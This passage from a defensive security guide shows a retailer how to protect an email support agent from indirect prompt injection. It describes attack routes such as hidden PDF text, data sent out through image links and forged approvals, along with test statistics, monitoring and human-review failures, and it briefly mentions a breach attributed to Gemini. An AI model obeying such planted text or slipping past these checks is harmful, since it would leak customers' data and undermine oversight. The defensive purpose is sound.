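Success rates also depend on how much effort the attacker makes. The rates under 1% come from replaying attacks written against other models, often older ones. Developers can train new models on such attacks, and the attacks do not change in response. Adaptive attackers can keep revising a text until it works on the model they are targeting.

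Test conditions can make attacks succeed more or less often than they would in practice. Gray Swan's contestants saw the whole conversation and knew which tool call they had to cause, but a stranger writing to the retailer would have neither advantage. Nasr and colleagues gave their search detailed feedback after each attempt. However, Gray Swan's contestants had only one turn, while a real attacker can exchange several emails with a support agent.

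Reported rates also depend on how attempts are scored. In Gray Swan's contest, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the harmful action in 1 to 3% of attempts. The official rates are lower because the agent also had to conceal the action, and in many of those attempts it didn't. A fraudulent refund costs the retailer the same amount whether or not the agent mentions it.

### What a test with no successes can prove

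Suppose the retailer makes 300 independent attempts to hijack its agent and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 1%. The retailer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, but the test cannot rule out a lower rate.

If an attack's true success rate is 1%, the chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Five hundred emails are 5% of the retailer's daily mail, and an attacker could spread them over a month at about 17 a day.

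| True rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 500 attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

The retailer would need about 30,000 attempts without a successful attack to show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 0.01%. *The Framing Gap* tested the ChatGPT product in 48 trials and no attack succeeded, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 7.4%.

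Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only a guide. In Gray Swan's contest, Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, at least one should have succeeded in about 30 scenarios (80%), but this happened in only 13. Although contestants did not divide their attempts evenly, the gap suggests that some scenarios were much easier to attack than others.

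Wording has a similar effect. If one email in a hundred always hijacks the agent and the other 99 never do, however often they are sent, the average success rate is 1%. But an attacker who finds the one that works can use it to hijack ticket after ticket. For the same reason, testing one planted text 300 times mostly measures how well that text works. The retailer learns more from testing 300 different texts, provided they are not all variations on a few templates.

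Attackers also learn from failed attempts, so later ones are more likely to succeed. The retailer can limit what they learn by replying from templates and not revealing why it blocked a message. These measures help less if the attacker can rent the same commercial model and practise on a copy of the support agent. The retailer would not see those attempts, and the first hostile email it received might work.

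### What these defences are good for

A well-trained model and a filter stop crude attacks, which anyone can copy from the internet. Even Nasr and colleagues, who broke every filter they tried, consider filters a useful part of a larger defence. Filters can also make an attack take more attempts. The search typically needed 13 attempts to break a case on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, and 46 with PIGuard. An automated attacker could make the extra attempts in minutes, but a person writing emails by hand might give up.

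The retailer should therefore choose a model with a good record against injection, and use it with the broad warning and the role labels recommended earlier. Before adding a filter, it should test the filter on a few thousand honest emails from its own archive. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of honest emails would affect about 100 customers a day. Sending flagged emails to staff, or to an agent without access to orders, is better than refusing them.

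A low attack success rate does not justify giving the agent broader tools. If the rate is 0.5%, an attacker who makes about 140 independent attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once. If the refund tool has no limit, one success could cause a loss of any size. With the refund limits described earlier, it would cause a loss of at most $50.

The published tests leave out much of what the retailer faces. In AgentDojo, the user is always honest, and no injection test counts a refund paid to a customer who lied about a broken item. Few tests cover false facts, and models can do much worse on those that do. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that write documents to show compliance with rules. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 10.7% of the time on average. Attempts to override its instructions never worked, but attempts to falsify the document worked in 45% of trials.

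The retailer can fill some of these gaps with its own test. It can copy the whole system, with invented customers and harmless versions of the seven tools, and plant text in every external source the agent reads, including delivery notes and attachments. Code should then check which refunds, emails and web requests the agent attempted and which ones the policy layer let through. The number attempted measures how often the model is fooled, and the number let through measures how well the whole system protects customers. The retailer should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, because a newer version may resist old attacks but be vulnerable to different ones.

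## Observation of running systems: monitoring and human review

Tests measure how an agent responds to an attack, but not how often attacks occur. To estimate that, researchers search live websites, network traffic and criminal forums. They have found thousands of instructions planted for AI systems. Very few of these seek private data, and researchers have found little proof of harm.

### Attacks observed in live use

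The largest count comes from Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, archived in October 2025, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Of 27,860 matches, they confirmed 12,075 as instructions meant for an AI system. The false matches included tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The instructions were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. Two other sources, which scan for internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387.

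Site operators had planted 78% of these instructions on their own sites, often to disrupt programs that copy web content, forbid reuse of that content or expose bots. Another 1,521 were meant to improve the reputation of a product, site or person. Only 13 were meant to obtain data, nine to extract the system's hidden instructions and four to extract secrets. These 13 still matter to the retailer because they mainly targeted customer-support agents.

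Khodayari and colleagues then gave 13 models pages containing 100 of the planted instructions and asked for a summary. The models followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs when the page arrived as plain text, and in 1.1% when it kept its web formatting. Small models reached 8% on plain text. Most of the planted text was invisible to human visitors, and converting a page to plain text removes the signs that it was hidden. Before converting a page, the retailer's `fetch_page` should therefore discard text that a browser would not display. The formatted pages were also too long for some models, which explains part of the lower rate on those pages. None of the models had tools, so the test did not measure how often an agent would take a harmful action.

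Google searched the same public archive and published its findings in April 2026. Phrase matching picked out candidate pages, Google's Gemini model classified them, and people checked the results. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the starting number may have been small. The few attempts at data theft were mostly crude, and Google saw no significant use of the methods that researchers had published in 2025.

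Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) reports cases from the security company Palo Alto Networks' monitoring data. One scam page advertising "military glasses" contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Other pages contained instructions meant to make an agent buy running shoes or send $5,000 to a payment account. Unit 42 describes the technique as "actively weaponized", but it rated each case by the page author's intent and knew of no confirmed case in which such text had fooled a working advertisement reviewer.

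Criminals have also started selling tools for these attacks. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (July 2026) found closed forums offering generators for hostile emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. A malware-scanning service detected nothing wrong with one of the PDFs, so the retailer's virus scanner may also miss such an attachment. Proofpoint had not seen regular or large-scale use of the technique, and suggests that criminals have little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works.

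It is unclear how organised indirect prompt injection is. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint took the reuse of templates across sites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases, but this reuse may not indicate organisation, because site owners also copy defensive wording from each other.

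These searches undercount attacks because they depend on known phrases, miss most pages behind a login, and cannot detect a site that shows hostile text only to AI visitors. None sampled customer email, so the retailer has to learn its attack rate from its own records.

### What to record for each ticket

Many companies log only what goes into a model and what comes out. Chu explains that checking input and output is enough for a plain language model, which takes no actions in between. But an agent may read records, open pages and attempt a refund before it replies with an ordinary apology. A log of prompts and answers misses these steps, as well as leaks like those in the *Silent Egress* test and any calls the policy layer blocked.

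The policy layer should write the log, because a hijacked agent could omit or falsify its own actions. For the late parcel, the record might contain:

| Part of the record | Content for the late-parcel ticket |
|---|---|
| Identity | Account number, and the checks that established it |
| Sources read | Customer's email (external), order fields (internal), late-delivery policy, version 12 (internal), tracking page (external) |
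| Tool calls | Each call in order, with its time, arguments and result |
| Policy decisions | Whether the code allowed, changed or blocked each call, and under which rule |
| Recipient | The address on file when the email went out |
| Final text | The exact email, after code had filled in the template |
| Versions | Model, instructions, policy rules and template |

Each document or passage needs a permanent identifier in the log, so that staff who later discover a planted passage can find every ticket in which a model read it. The log also has to keep a copy of the text the model received, because the carrier's page may change within the hour.

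The agent must have no tool that can read, edit or delete the log. One of the calendar invitations that Proofpoint examined contained instructions for the agent to upload data and then delete the hostile text. If the agent's mailbox held the only copy of that text, following those instructions could destroy the evidence.

The log soon contains more private data than the agent can access on any one ticket. At 10,000 emails a day, 90 days of logs cover 900,000 messages, many with names, addresses and complaints. Deleting logs sooner protects customers but makes it harder to investigate abuse discovered late. The abuse of Meta's recovery assistant ran for 44 days before Meta noticed, so logs kept for only 30 days would have been missing the first two weeks.

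A reasonable compromise is to store the two kinds of record separately. The retailer could keep identifiers, tool names and policy decisions for a year, and encrypted message text for 90 days. The logging code should remove payment card numbers, passwords and login codes before it writes anything. Only a few investigators should be able to open the text, and the system should record each time they do.

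Logged text is still external content, so an AI assistant that summarises the logs needs the same limits as the support agent, and investigators need the same plain-text display as other staff.

### Signals and decoys

Staff cannot read 10,000 records a day, so code has to pick out the unusual ones. The most useful signals concern what the agent did, though each of them can also have an innocent cause:

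| Signal | Example | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked call | The model adds a copy address to `send_reply`, which has no field for one | The model made a formatting mistake |
| Lookup unrelated to the ticket | A question about one parcel leads the agent to open three old orders | The customer gave the wrong order number |
| New link destination | A draft contains a domain that no earlier reply has used | A carrier has moved its tracking site |
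| Near-identical emails | Forty accounts send the same damage claim | A faulty batch, and customers sharing a complaint template |
| Access to a decoy | The agent opens an order that belongs to nobody | A staff audit or backup |

To find near-identical emails, the retailer can adapt the method Khodayari and colleagues used to find templates. They replaced numbers and codes with placeholders and grouped texts that shared enough words. An attacker can ask a language model to reword each email, so the code should also compare results and flag suspicious patterns, such as forty refunds for the same undamaged product.

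A decoy is a record that no legitimate task needs, such as an invented customer's order. If the agent opens it, the cause is probably an attack or a fault. The narrow order tool should prevent this, so an alert would also mean that the limit on accounts had failed. The retailer can place another decoy among the restricted documents, where `search_docs` should never find it for a customer.

A third decoy can detect data that has already leaked. The retailer adds an invented customer to its customer list, with a working email address that it uses nowhere else. Mail from a stranger to that address suggests that someone has copied the list. The address should be hard to guess, because spammers try common names at random.

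Backups, sales reports and staff searches should skip decoys or be exempt from the alert. Otherwise the alert will go off every night and staff will learn to ignore it. A decoy also won't detect an attacker who uses only the verified customer's own orders.

### Why an accurate detector can still waste the day

Suppose one of the retailer's 10,000 daily emails is an attack. A detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest emails. Over an average day, it catches 0.95 attacks and raises 9,999 × 1% ≈ 100 false alarms. If *p* is the share of emails that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks detected and *f* the share of honest emails flagged, the chance that an alert is real is:

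***pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)**

With these numbers, only about 0.9% of alerts, or one in 106, are real attacks. At five minutes per alert, an employee would spend more than eight hours a day on them, mostly reading complaints from honest customers. An attacker who adapts the wording to evade the detector would also lower the 95% detection rate.

An alert on a blocked action works differently, because it depends on what the agent attempted. Suppose that 60% of attacks lead to a seriously suspicious call that the policy layer blocks, and that honest tickets cause one in 0.02% of cases. The retailer would have to measure both rates, but the example shows the effect:

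| What raises the alert | Attacks caught per day | False alarms per day | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text detector | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% |
| Suspicious blocked call | 0.60 | 2 | 23% |
| Both on the same ticket | 0.57 | 0.02 | 97% |

The second rule catches fewer attacks but produces about three alerts a day, few enough for an employee to investigate properly. Some of the attacks it misses are harmless because the model ignored the hostile text. Others use only permitted actions, such as a refund within the limit for a false damage claim. Detecting these requires the comparisons across tickets described above.

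The last row assumes that the two kinds of false alarm are independent. In practice, a strangely formatted but legitimate email may cause both. If the detector flagged half of the legitimate tickets that had a blocked call, the combined rule would raise one false alarm a day, and about 36% of alerts would be real.

The retailer also has to choose which blocked calls count as suspicious. At Gusto, a company using Anthropic's coding agent, an automated check blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If the same share of the retailer's tickets included a blocked call and every block raised an alert, staff would receive 1,000 alerts a day. A call blocked for a wrongly formatted date should only add to a daily count. An attempt to contact an unapproved site or use an order from another account should raise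 an alert at once.

### How well people review an agent's actions

Some actions, such as a refund above $50, will still need a person's approval. Most of the evidence on how well human approval works comes from software development, where agents often ask permission before they run a command. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are safe.

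Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the vendor replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check its default, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where participants reviewed 238 actions that went beyond what the task required and approved 96 of them (40.3%). Even so, an approval step that lets through two in five such actions cannot be the only protection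 for a large refund.

In the same experiment's initial sample of 94 people, participants who wrote their own permission rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed each action. The retailer's refund rules therefore need a second reader and a set of test cases before they take effect.

Tiredness is one explanation for weak review. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review under time pressure, so repeated approval may reflect habit more than growing trust in the agent. PromptArmor has seen company teams build email workflows with no review because the automation was meant to remove people from the work.

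Poor information is another explanation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in working products show a raw command on a single line. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents with agents. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval request did not make the action's effect clear. Some incidents had both problems.

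Support staff may be better than programmers at reviewing an agent's actions, because a refund is easier to understand than a computer command. But if reviewers at the retailer approved every reply, each would handle nearly 500 a day, about 90% of them after the first 50. The retailer should instead ask for approval rarely and make each request worth reading. If its rules send 40 tickets a day for human review, reviewing each for three minutes takes two hours in total.

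Anthropic's figures give some support for asking users to approve larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of proposed plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably concern quality rather than safety, but they show that users read the plans.

The approval screen should state the effect in plain words, such as "Refund $120 to the original card for order A". It should take the amount and order history from company records and keep the model's explanation separate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four approval screens, one of which groups earlier actions by their combined consequence. For the retailer, such a screen would show that this is the customer's third damage claim in two months, rather than one refund alone.

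A refusal also has to last. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises the question of what "deny" means when an agent can find another way to do the same thing. If a reviewer refuses a refund, the code should block further refund requests on that order until an employee reopens the case. Otherwise the agent could reword the request and send it to a less careful reviewer.

The retailer can test its reviewers by occasionally adding a fake refund request that they should refuse. Code must block the refund even if a reviewer approves it. If reviewers approve 10 of 50 fake requests, they are missing 20%, and the retailer should give them fewer requests to review or improve the review screen before relying on them more.

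### When the reviewer and the model see different messages

A careful reviewer can still approve the wrong thing because, as Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found, an employee and a model can receive different versions of the same email. An email may carry a formatted version and a plain one, and nothing forces the two to match. The employee's mail program shows the formatted version, while the agent reads the plain one. Text can also be invisible on screen but present in what the model reads, and the sender's server can return a different image depending on who requests it.

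The employee then sees a routine request but not the instruction that the model read. Comparing the draft with the email on screen would not reveal where that instruction came from. Quoted text can also be mistaken for a previous approval from staff, as happened with the $4,200 refund described earlier.

Both problems have the same solution. The reviewer must see what the model read, and the refund code must accept only what the reviewer approved. The retailer can arrange this in four steps:

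1. When an email arrives, code makes one plain-text version and stores it. The model and the employee both read that version. Any hidden text either disappears for both or becomes visible to both.
2. The code ignores images held on outside servers. If the customer attaches a photograph, the code stores one copy and gives the same copy to the model and the employee.
3. The screen shows the whole email, including quoted text, in one box marked as the customer's words. Messages from staff appear elsewhere and come only from the company's own records.
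4. An approval is an entry in a company database, outside the email thread. It names the employee, the order, the exact amount and an expiry time, and it works once.

Before paying, the refund code checks for an approval entry that matches every detail of the refund. If the agent changes the amount from $120 to $150 after approval, the entry no longer matches and the payment fails. If someone writes in an email that a manager has agreed, it has no effect, because the code never checks emails for approvals.

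The original email should remain in restricted storage for investigators. A large difference between its two versions is another signal, but a weak one, because the two versions often differ in newsletters and automatic messages from honest senders too.

### Responding to an attack

Suppose an alert shows that three draft replies contained the same unapproved web address. The log reveals that all three tickets used one passage from a support document, into which an employee had pasted a customer's forum comment. The outbound control blocked these drafts, but staff do not yet know whether the passage affected other replies. They can work through the following steps:

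1. **Stop sending.** An employee turns off `send_reply`, `issue_refund` and the web tools with a switch in the policy layer. Incoming email waits in a queue. At 10,000 emails a day, every hour of delay would let through about 417 more replies.
2. **Revoke credentials.** The system cancels the credentials of all open tickets. Staff also replace any long-lived keys that the tools use for the payment and email services, if the agent could have exposed them.
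3. **Find the affected tickets.** Investigators copy the logs, then search for every ticket that used the passage since it entered the index. They separate tickets where the model only read it from those where the policy layer blocked an action and those where an email, refund or web request went out.
4. **Clean the index.** Staff remove the passage from the document and the index, along with any summaries the agent wrote from it. They then repeat the original searches to check that no copy remains.
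5. **Notify customers.** The retailer contacts everyone whose data left or who received a false message, using the contact details on file. It explains what happened and what to do, such as ignoring a link.

The switch must not depend on the model, and the employee on duty must have permission to use it without waiting for a manager. Stopping everything delays honest customers, so once staff know which source caused the problem, they can restore service for simple tickets first. During the stoppage, code can send each verified customer one fixed acknowledgement.

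Step 3 also determines the deadline for some of the other steps. If personal data has leaked, European Union law generally requires a company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Without records of tool calls, a retailer may be unable to work out in that time which customers were affected, and might have to warn everyone whose ticket the agent handled.

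Before switching the tools back on, staff should run the hostile passage through the test copy of the system and confirm that the corrected version resists it. They should also close the route by which the passage entered the index. In this example, the approval procedure let an employee paste a customer's words into an internal document, and until it changes, another employee could do the same.

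## The complete design applied to one hostile email

The retailer's system handles every email in nine steps. Language models do part of the work in steps 3, 4 and 6, and ordinary code does everything else. Steps 4 and 5 repeat for each tool call.

| Step | What happens | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receive | The mail server accepts the email | Sender authentication, a filter for automatic replies, one plain-text version |
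| 2. Identify | Code matches the sender to an account | An account number on the ticket that the model cannot change |
| 3. Read | The reader model fills in a request type and an order | A fixed menu, and labels for the customer's own orders |
| 4. Choose an action | The actor model follows the staff-written program for that request | No access to the email's text |
| 5. Check the tool call | The policy layer allows, changes or blocks the call | Account limit, approved sites, refund limits |
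| 6. Compose | The actor picks a template and code fills it in | Values from company records or the carrier |
| 7. Check the message | Code examines the draft | Approved links, ownership of order numbers and addresses, maximum length |
| 8. Send | The mail service sends the reply | The address on file, limits on the number of replies |
| 9. Record | The policy layer writes the log | Storage that the agent cannot reach, alerts |

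### A request for other customers' addresses

Suppose a customer with a real account and three recent orders emails to ask where a late parcel is. The attached PDF contains white text on a white background that tells the agent to include other customers' addresses in its reply. Assume that any model that reads this text does whatever the attacker wants.

The email correctly passes the first two steps because it really comes from the customer's mailbox. Identification does not stop this attacker, but it puts the attacker's own account number on the ticket, and every later tool takes the number from there.

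The hijacked reader must then return a request type and an order. Code accepts only the five types on the menu and the labels A, B, C or "none", and no combination of these means "other people's addresses". The most harmful choice left is probably "damaged item", which only starts the refund checks. The theft therefore fails at step 3, before the system opens an order.

To test the later steps, suppose a developer has added a free-text summary that carries the hostile text to the actor. Suppose also that nothing holds the actor to the staff-written program, so it can request any tool in any order:

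| What the hijacked actor tries | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Open another customer's order | `get_order` has no field for a customer and accepts only the labels A, B and C |
| Find a customer list with `search_docs` | The search leaves out documents that this customer may not read |
| Send data to the attacker's site with `fetch_page` | The tool accepts only an order label and builds the carrier's address itself |
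| Pay a refund | The agent does not have `issue_refund` on the second day of a delay |
| Copy the reply to someone else | `send_reply` has no field for another recipient |
| Tell staff through `escalate` that a manager has approved the request | Staff look for approvals in the company database, not in the ticket |

When the actor writes a reply, it has only the attacker's own orders, documents that the attacker may read, and the carrier's date, so there is no stolen address for the message check to find. The fixed recipient gives no protection here because the address on file is the attacker's.

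The log now shows several tool calls that a ticket about a late parcel wouldn't require, which raises an alert. The employee who investigates should not assume that the customer is guilty, because the customer may have forwarded a document that someone else wrote.

The attacker's best remaining option is probably `escalate`. The employee who receives the ticket may be able to open any account, so an attacker who failed to hijack the agent could still succeed by persuading that employee. The screen where staff answer escalated tickets should therefore show only the verified customer's records, and staff should have to give a reason before opening another account.

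### Removing one control at a time

Several controls did nothing against this email because they exist for other attacks. The table removes them one at a time, with the models still hijacked:

| Control removed | What becomes possible | What still limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sender authentication | A stranger can open a ticket as any customer by forging an address | The answer goes to the real customer |
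| Fixed menu between reader and actor | The email's text can choose the tool calls | The calls reach only the sender's own account |
| Account limit on the tools | The agent can read any customer's order | The message check catches addresses in their usual form |
| Approved sites for web requests | Text on a carrier's page can make the agent send the customer's address to an outsider | Each ticket gives access to only one customer's data |
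| Fixed recipient | The agent can write to any address the attacker supplies, in the company's name | The message check removes links, and the system limits the number of emails |
| Message check | A hostile web page can put a scam link in a customer's reply | Templates leave no room for a link in common answers |
| Refund limits | The agent can refund whatever customers have paid | Refunds go to the original payment method |
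| Log and alerts | The attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and staff cannot tell whom to warn | The other controls still work |

Once both models are hijacked, the account limit is the main thing keeping other customers' addresses from this attacker. Without it, the actor could read any order. If the actor could also write free-form replies about orders, it could disguise the addresses to get them past the message check. Under the limits suggested earlier, a reply holds about 15 records and an account gets five replies a day, so one account could collect up to about 75 records a day.

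The account limit has three layers: a tool with no customer field, a credential for one account, and a database that hides other customers' rows. Staff should test each layer with the other two switched off. Otherwise one working layer can hide the failure of the other two until it fails as well.

All three layers rely on the account number from step 2. If the code matches an email to the wrong account, the tools open the wrong person's orders. However, the reply also goes to the address on that account, so the owner gets a puzzling email but their data isn't exposed. It is more dangerous if two steps use different accounts. For example, a reused database connection might still carry the previous ticket's account number, and the system would then send one customer's order to another.

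The message check is well suited to catching that error, because a model that is working normally writes an address in the usual form, and the check can detect that it belongs to someone else. A hijacked model can disguise the address, so the check protects better against the retailer's own bugs than against an attacker.

### MATRA's ratings for a similar agent

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) analyses almost the same attack on a much less restricted agent. In its example, a developer who runs a booking platform alone uses OpenClaw to read and answer customers' emails. The agent can also run commands, including queries to the live customer database. A malicious customer hides instructions in an attachment to get other customers' details.

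MATRA is a method for rating such risks. It starts from the harm and works back to the attack in four stages:

1. The analyst maps how data moves through the system and lists what needs protecting.
2. The company rates the damage if each item leaked, changed or became unavailable. It does this for each kind of attacker with a motive and a way in, and for accidents.
3. The analyst draws an attack tree, which splits each harm into the objectives an attacker must achieve and lists the routes to each one in this particular system.
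4. The analyst rates each route's likelihood from the attacker's skill and the controls in the way.

An attacker needs only the easiest route to each objective but must achieve every objective. If Low, Moderate and High count as 1, 2 and 3, the calculation is:

**risk = impact × min over objectives (max over routes of likelihood)**

For the malicious customer, there are two objectives: making the agent obey and getting the data out. The impact of leaking customer data is High. The ratings are:

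| Controls | Making the agent obey | Getting the data out | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | High | High | 9, Very High |
| Isolated code execution | High | High | 9, Very High |
| A list of permitted recipients and a filter for web addresses that carry data | High | Low | 3, Moderate |

With isolation, the agent's commands run in a container with no network access, so they can no longer send data to a website. But OpenClaw's message tool runs outside the container and can still email the data. The agent can also put the data in the web address of an image, which the developer's Telegram app fetches automatically. Closing one route leaves the rating unchanged because the attacker can use another that is just as easy.

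The final rating depends on who is on the list of permitted recipients. A support agent has to answer its customers, and in this scenario the attacker is a customer. If the list includes everyone who writes in, the agent can send out the stolen records in an ordinary reply, as happened in PromptArmor's attack through a web form. Limiting the list to the developer's own contacts would prevent this, but the agent could not answer support email by itself.

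The retailer can avoid the problem by treating access to the data as a separate objective. On the same scale, making the agent obey might rate 3, reading other customers' orders 1, and getting data to the attacker 3. The lowest rating is 1, so the risk is 1 × 3 = 3. Without the account limit, the rating for reading other customers' orders rises to 3 and the risk to 9. These numbers are illustrative, but they lead to the same conclusion as the trace, which is that the retailer should concentrate on what the agent can read because this attacker will always receive the reply.

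Van hamme and colleagues base their ratings on expert judgement about a modelled system, so a drop from 9 to 3 does not mean attacks would succeed a third as often. They also warn that the calculation may understate the risk when several moderately likely routes combine, and that an analyst can miss a route. The method is still useful for a retailer because it requires someone to list every way out before choosing a control.

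### Releasing the agent in stages

The retailer should not switch on all seven tools on the same day. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK co-wrote, recommends phased deployment. The agent gets more access and independence as evidence accumulates, and loses them again after failures. For the retailer, this could mean four stages:

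| Stage | What the agent may do | Test before this stage begins | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drafts only | Write replies that staff check and send | In a copy of the system with invented customers, the log records every call and the off switch works | Staff stop correcting planted errors |
| 2. Answers without private data | Answer policy questions automatically, with no access to orders or refunds | Staff find no serious error in 300 random drafts, and no planted text gets an unapproved link or web request out | A customer receives a wrong policy answer |
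| 3. Answers about the customer's own orders | Use `get_order` and the carriers' pages | A script posing as a hijacked model fails to get any data from a second invented account | Any reply contains another customer's data |
| 4. Limited refunds | Use `issue_refund` within the limits | The same script fails to exceed any refund limit | The refund total differs from the payment company's records |

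Developers can test stages 3 and 4 without a successful prompt injection by replacing the model with a short script that makes every forbidden call: one with another account's order number, one with a label that does not exist, one with an extra recipient, and one with a malformed date. The policy layer should block all of them, and a single failure is enough to stop the release.

For refunds, the script should test for each counting error described earlier, such as two requests arriving together, and attempt a forty-first refund of $50 in one day. Stage 4 can begin with delivery charges alone, because company records show whether a parcel is late, whereas a damage claim depends on the customer's word.

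During stage 1, staff can give the agent a few hundred of the day's emails and answer the rest as before. A few of the agent's drafts should contain planted errors, such as a wrong return deadline. Code stops these drafts in the same way as the fake refund requests. If staff approve the planted errors without correcting them, their approval of the other drafts proves little, and the agent is not ready for stage 2.

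Whenever the retailer adopts a new model, tool or carrier, it should repeat the tests for every stage the agent has reached. It should also add new attacks to the tests from time to time. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* reports that NIST, the US standards institute, learned from its experiments on agent hijacking that evaluations have to anticipate weaknesses nobody knows about yet. The retailer should keep the previous version of the whole system, including its instructions and policy rules, so that staff can restore it within minutes.

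The Australian guidance is stricter than this plan in that it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Answering policy questions clearly qualifies. Telling customers about their own orders arguably does too, if the account limit holds, but a home address is sensitive for some people. Refunds are the hardest to fit within that advice, even with a $50 limit. A cautious retailer could stop at stage 3 and have the agent prepare refunds for staff to approve.

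### OWASP's and NIST's guidance for agents

OWASP publishes a separate list of risks for agents, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce with an incident for most entries. The retailer can use it to look for gaps in the design:

| OWASP's risk | The retailer's main control | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Fixed menu between reader and actor | A wrong choice from the menu |
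| Tool misuse | Narrow tools | Misuse within the limits |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Account number set by code, short-lived credentials | A stolen mailbox |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Few outside components, each with its own credential | A compromised supplier |
| Unexpected code execution | No tool that runs code | Flaws in the software that opens attachments |
| Memory and context poisoning | Approval of each internal document | An approved document that is wrong |
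| Insecure communication between agents | Fixed fields instead of free text | False values in those fields |
| Cascading failures | System-wide limits and an off switch | Delays for honest customers |
| Exploitation of human trust | Approval screens that use company records | Reviewer mistakes |
| Rogue agents | The same checks on every call, whatever caused it | Misuse within the limits |

The comparison reveals one missing control. The agent cannot run code, but the retailer's software has to open PDFs and photographs from strangers, and a hostile file can exploit a flaw in that software before any model reads the text. The program that extracts the text should therefore run in its own container, with no network access and no credentials. Isolation works here because the program has no other way to send anything out, whereas OpenClaw has its message tool.

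OWASP's general advice also favours narrow tools. It recommends "least agency", giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. In OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications, "excessive agency" rose from sixth place to third. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity says that expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. Zenity sells agent security, but his priority, limiting what a fooled agent can reach, mostly requires design work from a retailer. OWASP has also taken over an Agent Control Standard for enforcing rules while an agent runs, which a retailer could compare with its own policy layer.

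NIST has less to offer so far. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt its main catalogue of security controls to AI, which US agencies have had to call "super intelligence" since an executive order of September 2026. As of the project's October update, a single agent was only a proposed use case, and the one outline available covered predictive AI. NIST also plans to revise its guidance on incident response and logging for AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

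The closest finished document is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it "may also apply" to companies that deploy them. The retailer already follows several of the practices summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, including least privilege, lists of permitted network addresses and a quick way to stop the agent. Another practice is to start or resume an agent's work only when the organisation's leadership is satisfied with a structured risk assessment. The retailer could easily add this by having a named manager sign off each release stage.

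The document's central definition covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take, so it excludes the hostile email, where an adversary gave the instructions. The retailer should treat the email as an ordinary security incident, but use the same response plan for attacks and model errors, because staff will seldom know at first which of the two caused a strange tool call.

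*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, a TechRadar opinion article by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, points out that the practices do not cover monitoring of the accounts and access tokens that a deployed agent uses to act on other systems. Each day, the retailer can compare its own log with the records of its payment and email providers. A refund or email with no matching ticket suggests that someone has stolen a credential or found a way round the policy layer. The article also reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm one breach by its Gemini model. After a delay that long, the retailer would have deleted the message text, which it keeps for 90 days, but would still have the record of tool calls, which it keeps for a year.

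### Air Canada and the wrong answer nobody planted

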